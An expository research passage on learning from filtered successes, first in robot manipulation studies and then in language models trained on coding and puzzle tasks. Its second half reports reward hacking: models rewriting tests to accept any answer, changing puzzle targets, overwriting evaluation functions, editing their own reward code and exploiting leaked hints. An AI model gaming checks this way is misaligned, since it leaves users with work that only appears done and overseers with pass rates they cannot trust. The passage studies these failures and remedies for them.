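Filtered cloning worked better for Guo and colleagues, who started with only 25 demonstrations per task. A real robot arm practiced five kinds of task, including stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard, in two rounds of 50 trials each. The full method raised the success rate by 39.2 points. Of these, 11.6 came from imagined trials generated with a *world model*, which predicts what the robot's cameras would show, and that leaves about 28 for filtered cloning on the real trials. The gains may not continue for long. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), filtered cloning ran for 20 rounds of 20 trials, and success rose early and then leveled off.

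Two prominent studies that report gains use other methods. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a VLA to predict the number of steps $d(o,g)$ left until it reaches goal $g$. The reward for each movement is the reduction in this number:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g).$$

A trial counts as a success once $d$ is close to zero. The VLA outputs its movements as tokens with known probabilities, so it could be trained with REINFORCE. In simulation, practice raised the success rate at pushing blocks from 45% to 75%, while using eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

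*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduced RECAP, which trains on all trials. People judge whether each trial succeeded, and a value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success. RECAP labels a step positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. About 40% of the steps in new trials usually do. Human operators sometimes correct the robot, and RECAP always labels their corrections positive.

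RECAP also rewards speed. A robot folding T-shirts and shorts already succeeded nearly every time, but two rounds of 300 trials without human corrections raised the number of items it folded per hour by 50%. On this task, Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, which resembles filtered cloning because it gives little weight to steps with a low advantage. Advantage-weighted regression, trained on the same data, produced a policy that was reasonably successful but much slower. PPO also did much worse than RECAP, but it had to reuse old data, which it isn't designed to do.

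In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that filtered cloning mostly made policies worse. They compared it with their own method, which adjusts a model's internal activations without retraining it. For each simulated task, they ran 30 trials (according to the appendix) or 15 (according to the main text) and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the successes.

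The table compares the studies. The VLA in the last three rows is $\pi_{0.5}$, as in the chess study:

| Task | Method | Practice | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, simulated (Kripner and Straka) | Filtered cloning | 1,000 trials | 32% | 34% |
| Pushing blocks, simulated (Ghasemipour and colleagues) | REINFORCE | Roughly 850 trials | 45% | 75% |
| Pushing blocks, real | REINFORCE | About 20 hours on 3 or 4 robots | 62–63% | 87–88% |
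| Pushing a banana, real | REINFORCE | About 8 hours on 2 robots | 63% | 85% |
| Making espresso, real (Amin and colleagues) | RECAP | 843 trials, about half with corrections | Roughly 80% or more | Over 90% |
| MetaWorld, simulated (Miao and colleagues) | Filtered cloning | 30 trials per task | 69% | 53% |
| LIBERO-10, simulated | Filtered cloning | 30 trials per task | 43% | 40% |
| RoboCasa, simulated | Filtered cloning | 30 trials per task | 40% | 31% |

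The starting rate for espresso is inferred from the finding that practice roughly halved the failure rate. Miao and colleagues also tested two other VLAs. Filtered cloning helped in only one case, raising $\pi_0$-FAST from 71% to 76% on MetaWorld.

The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting to so few trials. On MetaWorld, a task supplied only about 150 training examples. In a preliminary run that also retrained the part of the model that processes images, the success rate on one task fell from 83% to zero. The researchers then froze that part and stopped training after 200 updates, but most policies still performed worse than before.

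### Failures that pass the detector

A detector that accepts some failures does more harm when the policy is weak. If $p$ is the policy's success rate, and the detector accepts a share $t$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures, then the share of failures among the accepted trials is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

With $t$ at 95% and $f$ at 10%, failures make up 20% of the training data for a policy that succeeds 30% of the time, but only 1% for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

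Guo and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf vision-language model was not accurate enough to judge trials. They fine-tuned it on trials with known outcomes and accepted a trial only if the model gave "yes" a high enough probability, which removed many false successes. The world model also showed false successes when they trained it only on demonstrations, in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. Adding the robot's own trials, including failures, to the training data reduced this to 1 of 20.

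Camera images can also fail to show whether a trial succeeded. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a peg into a socket, the images did not show whether the peg had gone all the way in, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a reward based on the simulator's record. On a real robot, that would require another sensor.

The same study also includes the most direct test of how much feedback quality matters. It kept the same starting policies but replaced the reward model with versions that had less pretraining, and the resulting policies were clearly worse. With the best reward model, a policy that started from 20% of the demonstrations ended up better than one that started from 80% with a weaker reward model.

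A trial can also succeed despite poor behavior. *FailPatch* (2026) reports that 5 to 7 of every 50 successful trials on a task contained a serious flaw, such as picking up the wrong object first, a collision or a failed placement. Removing these trials would also remove some useful examples of the robot recovering from a mistake. *DreamVLA* (2026) warns that successful trials may contain few recoveries anyway and that difficult scenes supply fewer of them. It therefore adds examples of an expert recovering from the trained policy's failures.

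Detector errors can't explain the null result in chess, because the simulator recorded every outcome exactly.

### Other explanations for the difference

The strength of the starting policy doesn't explain the pattern by itself, though it has been only partly tested. REINFORCE brought large gains from starting success rates of 45% and 63%, and even from 22% when Ghasemipour and colleagues moved a policy from real robots to a simulator. Kripner and Straka found no gain from either 32% or 60%, but their result at 60% is weak evidence. After 79,000 updates, the policy trained with outcome labels scored 46% and plain cloning scored 48%. Plain cloning had by then used less than half of its 10,000 demonstrations, so more data of the same quality could hardly have helped. Their version of RECAP also left out the original's special pretraining and human corrections, and no experiment isolated the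 effect of either.

Nobody has measured how much the robots' choices affect success, which Russo calls action-influence. Success may depend mostly on the starting position. Suppose half of the chess moves are easy and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half succeed 4% of the time. The average success rate is 32%, but 94% of the successful trials are easy moves, so the data contains few examples of the hard ones.

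The clearest improvements came in tasks where the robot failed because of an identifiable choice. In one test of RECAP, a T-shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up, and the robot often folded it the other way. Two rounds of 600 trials raised success to 97%. *TraceFlow* (2026) describes a robot that had to pack objects in a set order. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers its movements toward those in past successes and away from those in past failures. Completed trials rose from 21 to 39 of 50, and to 47 after the robot added its own trials to the record. Trials in which it packed objects in the wrong order fell from 20 to none. In chess, many failures came from toppling pieces, which an error of a few millimeters can cause. This fits the idea that choices matter more in some tasks than in others, but the studies also differ in many other ways.

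The role of chance is also untested. These methods accept a trial after a single success, whereas Go-Explore's simulated arm had to succeed almost every time. Measuring chance would require repeating the same movements from the same starting position. Physical chance probably matters less in the chess simulator than on the real arm, because the simulator doesn't model how the arm's plastic parts bend.

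Luck also matters less with more trials. Suppose a careful grasp works 60% of the time and a hasty one 40%, and the robot tries each 15 times. The hasty grasp will have more successes about 10% of the time, and filtered cloning will then favor it. With 500 trials of each, this would almost never happen. Luck could have contributed to the losses that Miao and colleagues saw with 30 trials per task, but it is a less likely explanation for the null result in chess.

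## Exploits that pass the success filter

More trials would show whether a robot's success was lucky, but they would not reveal an exploit such as the treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge. Language models that write code have many more opportunities for exploits, since the success filter is usually a set of tests that a model can sometimes pass by tampering with them. Faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer also passes the filter but often fails on the next problem, while tampering with the tests works on every problem.

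Several research groups have built tasks with a known loophole so that they can count legitimate successes and exploits separately. In these tasks, exploits spread under both filtered cloning and on-policy training if the model tries them at least occasionally.

### How an exploit's share grows

Suppose a model tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts and works honestly in the rest. The exploit always passes the filter, and honest work passes 40% of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, the filter keeps 100 exploits and 3,960 honest solutions, so exploits make up 2.5% of the training data. A model that copies this mix exactly will use the exploit 2.5% of the time in the next round.

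Let $x_n$ be the exploit's share of attempts after $n$ rounds, $q$ the rate at which it passes and $h$ the rate at which honest work passes. As with Russo's two slot machines, each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates, here $q/h = 2.5$:

$$\frac{x_n}{1-x_n} = \frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\left(\frac{q}{h}\right)^n.$$

| Rounds | Exploit's share of attempts | Attempts that pass | Attempts that honestly solve the task |
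|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.6% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 43.6% | 37.6% |
| 4 | 28.3% | 57.0% | 28.7% |
| 6 | 71.1% | 82.7% | 11.5% |
| 8 | 93.9% | 96.3% | 2.4% |

Developers who looked only at the pass rate would see steady progress. Russo proved that this same update never lowers the success rate, and the rate does rise, but passing the filter no longer means that the agent did what the developers want.

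The exploit's starting share mainly affects the timing. If the model began with the exploit in 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, the same growth would be delayed by about 2.5 rounds. The honest pass rate matters more. If honest work passed 95% of the time, the odds would grow by only 5% per round, and the exploit would need about 90 rounds to reach half of all attempts. Exploits should therefore spread fastest on tasks that the model can't yet do. The calculation keeps the honest pass rate fixed, but training often raises it, which slows the exploit down.

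On-policy training has the same pull. At the start of the example, the average attempt earns 0.406. An exploit earns 0.594 more than that, while an honest attempt earns 0.006 less on average, so both REINFORCE and GRPO make the exploit more likely. For a policy with only these two options, the REINFORCE gradient for the log-odds of the exploit is

$$x(1-x)(q-h).$$

The training update favors the exploit whenever the exploit passes more often than honest work, but the update is 25 times as large when the exploit's share is 50% as when it is 1%. In an on-policy run, cheating may therefore stay rare for a long time and then rise rapidly.

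*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs in which Qwen3 models could earn full reward on programming problems either by solving them or by using a loophole. It measured the onset of cheating, defined as the first step at which at least half of the attempts used the loophole. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach this point earlier, and runs with identical settings reached it at different times.

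Their simulator tracks how likely the model is to solve each problem honestly or to cheat. Part of each update multiplies the existing tendency to cheat, much like the formula above. Another part adds to it, so a rewarded exploit on one problem can make cheating more likely on problems where the model had hardly tried it. This is possible because a neural network uses the same weights for all problems, and it wouldn't happen with exact copying within each problem.

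Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for eight new configurations of a 4-billion-parameter model. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each configuration to predict its other runs gave an error of 23.5%.

Sampling more attempts per problem also made cheating start earlier, probably because the model found the exploit sooner. If an exploit appears in 0.5% of attempts, a group of 16 has an 8% chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance. Cheating also started earlier when training began with easy problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come at the end, when few honest successes compete with the exploit. Four orders that they designed and selected with the simulator delayed the onset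 of cheating by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler ones.

### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle to track cheating from the training data into on-policy training. The model has to reach a target by combining the given numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each number exactly once. It receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another with a program that tests the answer. It returns both files and earns the reward if the returned test passes, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or changing the test. The researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle, but did not use this check as a reward.

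The goal of one puzzle is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96, which can be done with 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. A trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote that simple combinations did not work and replaced the test with one that accepts any answer. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 175 and changed the target to match.

The training data came from a teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini, so the study tests the success filter, not self-imitation. The teacher wrote about 16,000 attempts, and the filter kept the 15,599 in which the returned test passed. In about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, the teacher had cheated, which it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on everything the filter kept, then trained them with GRPO on new puzzles.

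Fine-tuning alone left the cheating rate near zero. During GRPO, the cheating rate rose to between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, while the rate of honest solutions fell. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose the most probable next word, and on 85.0% when it sampled instead. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The model cheated in 4.7% of attempts after fine-tuning and in most attempts after GRPO.

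Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did. Khalifa and colleagues think how often a model cheats may depend on its size, design and earlier training, but they did not separate these causes.

A model can also learn an exploit through on-policy training, without a teacher. When Khalifa and colleagues applied GRPO to eight models without fine-tuning them first, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. Qwen2.5-3B eventually cheated on about 60% of puzzles, always by changing the puzzle. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always replaced the test. It may have learned this exploit from the teacher's episodes, although the two models also differ in size.

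Whether a model finds an exploit depends on the task as well as the model. Qwen3-4B did not learn to cheat on the number puzzles with GRPO alone. But in *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), it could overwrite the function that evaluated its programs, and it learned to do so within about 100 steps in every observed run. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used a different set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found that Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

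The cheating in Countdown-Code also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the models could see up to three of the tests. Khalifa and colleagues had GPT-5-nano judge the solutions that passed these visible tests. The share it classified as cheating rose from 3% before any training to 38% after GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models typically wrote the expected results into their programs instead of replacing the test. On harder LeetCode problems, the rates after training were lower, at 10% to 14%.

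### Five, ten or twenty percent

Some models may have resisted only because they had seen too few cheating episodes. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 episodes, replacing honest episodes with cheating ones until these made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. After GRPO, the models cheated at roughly these rates:

| Model | 5% cheating episodes | 10% or 20% cheating episodes |
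|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

All three models started cheating later when the starting share was 5% than when it was higher. Llama-3.2-3B behaved as the growth calculation predicts, since the starting share affected only how soon it reached 80%. The Qwen models leveled off well below that, possibly because they became so good at honest solutions that cheating no longer had much advantage.

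The share of cheating episodes seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B reached 80% after training on 100 cheating episodes among 2,000, but stayed below 20% with about 190 among 15,599. The larger set also contained far more honest solutions, which would have raised the model's honest pass rate.

Fine-tuning on a slightly contaminated set may even have reduced cheating in Qwen2.5-3B. The model's cheating rate was 19% when it was fine-tuned on a set with 5% cheating episodes before GRPO, compared with about 60% when it went straight to GRPO. The other 95% of the set were honest solutions, which may have left the model with less to gain from cheating afterwards. The comparison included no set without cheating episodes, so the size of that effect is unknown.

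### Removing the cheating episodes

The simplest remedy is to remove the exploits before training. Khalifa and colleagues checked the kept episodes against the original puzzles, deleted those in which the model had cheated, and repeated the same fine-tuning and GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and by the end the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating, the best result of any remedy they tried.

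This required an exact check of each episode, but only once, before training. It worked even though the reward during GRPO still had the loophole, because Qwen2.5-7B did not find the exploit on its own. The two models that learned to cheat from GRPO alone could presumably do so again after training on clean data. A self-imitation loop would need the check in every round.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried remedies during GRPO. Telling the model not to modify the test quickly reduced cheating but damaged honest performance, and honest solutions fell to zero under the stricter wording of the instruction. Reducing the reward for detected cheating worked better. An honest solution earned 1 and a detected exploit earned $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and honest performance kept improving.

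The growth calculation implies that a penalty of $p$ removes the incentive to cheat only where honest attempts have an average return above $1-p$. With $p = 0.25$, cheating still has a higher average return on any puzzle that the model solves honestly less than 75% of the time. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better.

Both remedies depend on recognizing the exploit. Ward and colleagues found that filtering with an imperfect detector can leave in place the forms of cheating it misses.

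### Models trained on their own exploits

Experiments in which a model copies its own exploits are rarer. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o-mini worked through five tasks that Denison and colleagues designed for *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). The tasks reward increasingly serious cheating, from agreeing with the user's opinions to marking unfinished work as complete on a checklist. The last task, used only for testing, lets the model edit the code that calculates its reward.

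The training method was expert iteration, also called filtered behavior cloning, with one round per task. Honest attempts could not earn a high reward in these tasks, so every attempt that passed the filter was an exploit.

Two of the three runs stopped after the second task because the model had produced fewer than ten exploits to copy on the third task. The model never edited its reward code.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then let the model see its reward, reflect on how to improve and try again, up to five times per task. It wrote the same total amount of text as before but found more exploits. After training on these exploits, it edited its reward code in two of the three runs. It did so very rarely, but even when it had only one attempt. Reflection also helped without any training. On the fourth task, GPT-4o-mini found no exploit in 10,000 separate attempts, but found one in 2% of the sequences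 with reflection.

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) ran 15 rounds of expert iteration with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each of 400 prompts and learned from the highest-reward answer. The prompts came from four sets of tasks that rewarded behavior such as agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. On four sets it had not trained on, the model exploited the reward 2.6 times as often as before. The increases ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points.

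The model wrote its reasoning in a hidden section that did not affect the reward, but fine-tuning trained it to imitate both the reasoning and the answer. After training, the model referred more often in its reasoning to the user's beliefs and to how someone would evaluate the answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues think this helps explain why the behavior spread to new tasks. All the training prompts rewarded cheating, which is unusual in practice. The experiment also did not include an on-policy method for comparison.

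In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems where the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as an identification number. A set of programming problems had a similar loophole that gave away part of the task. To test whether the model relied on the hint, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model still succeeded.

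They stopped on-policy training early, before cheating had taken over. From that point, they either continued the on-policy training or had the model answer all the training problems and fine-tuned it on a selection of its own correct answers. The table shows how often the model solved test problems honestly, and how often it succeeded when it could use the loophole:

| Training | Math, honest | Math, with loophole | Code, honest | Code, with loophole |
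|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| More on-policy training | 5.7% | 67.9% | 16.2% | 81.9% |
| Own correct answers, random selection | 32.0% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Own correct answers, filtered with TRACE | 35.0% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Own correct answers, filtered with GRIFT | 37.1% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 32.8% |
| On-policy training without the loophole | 48.4% | – | 36.5% | – |

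On math, more on-policy training nearly eliminated honest success, while one round of copying raised it slightly. On code, both reduced it by about the same amount. These results don't show that copying is safer in general, because the agent did only one round of copying, while the on-policy run continued for many updates. In the growth calculation, one round of copying does little harm, but eight rounds are enough for the exploit to dominate.

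The two filters are meant to detect cheating from the answer itself. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at different points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model gives the right answer after very little reasoning, it probably used the hint. GRIFT calculates how training on each answer would change the model's weights and sorts the answers into two groups by these changes. A stronger language model then reads 16 answers from each group and decides which group came from cheating.

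GRIFT did best on both tasks, but still fell well short of training without the loophole. Of the math answers it kept, 88% passed the test with the wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE. The 12% that failed is about ten times the share of cheating episodes in the original Countdown-Code data, so further rounds of training on such answers could still spread cheating. GRIFT's accuracy also dropped once more than 90% of answers were exploits, because its sorting method tends to produce groups of similar size, so it works best early in training.

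### Cheating learned from honest answers

A model can learn to cheat even from answers that don't cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with some test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, a program had to treat the wrong one as a special case.

They produced the training data in three steps:

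1. An instruction told the model to pass the tests even if this required special treatment of incorrect ones. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones. A language model checked for any remaining exploits, and the researchers then inspected the data by hand. This left 146 honest answers.
3. They removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the answers.

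On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before. The increase was nearly as large as with ordinary fine-tuning on answers that all involved cheating. One reader pointed out that this comparison is misleading because ordinary fine-tuning kept the instruction to cheat in the prompt, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to.

The change of prompt was essential, because the same honest answers reduced cheating when the instruction stayed in place during training. Filtering therefore worked as intended when the model trained on the prompts it had answered. But some self-training methods change the prompt, as STaR does when it removes its hints before training.

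Another reader objected that some of the published reasoning looked very suspicious. In one case, the model considered adding exceptions for the incorrect tests before deciding to write the correct program first. The reader argued that the result would be only slightly surprising if all the reasoning was like this. In reply, the researchers looked at ten random answers and found two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. They also had a language model classify the whole set. Half of the answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong.

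These figures support the explanation that the model learned to think about passing tests, and that this led it to cheat later. The filter checked only the final program, but the model was also trained to imitate everything before it.

Other explanations remain possible. One reader suggested that the filter might have removed the problems where the model was most likely to cheat, leaving those where it talked about cheating but had little reason to do it. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because the model usually gives at least one honest answer even when cheating is likely. Another reader suspected that the language model had missed some exploits, and the researchers did find two or three, which they removed by hand. They had also seen the effect earlier in a multiple-choice version, where nobody needed to judge whether an answer cheated.

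Among other models, training on the same 146 answers increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it. For a model that already cheats often, the honest programs in the answers may have more effect than the reasoning that comes with them.

Azarbal and colleagues do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. They agree that the clearest next test is to train on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating no longer increased, a filter for such data would have to check the reasoning as well as the result.
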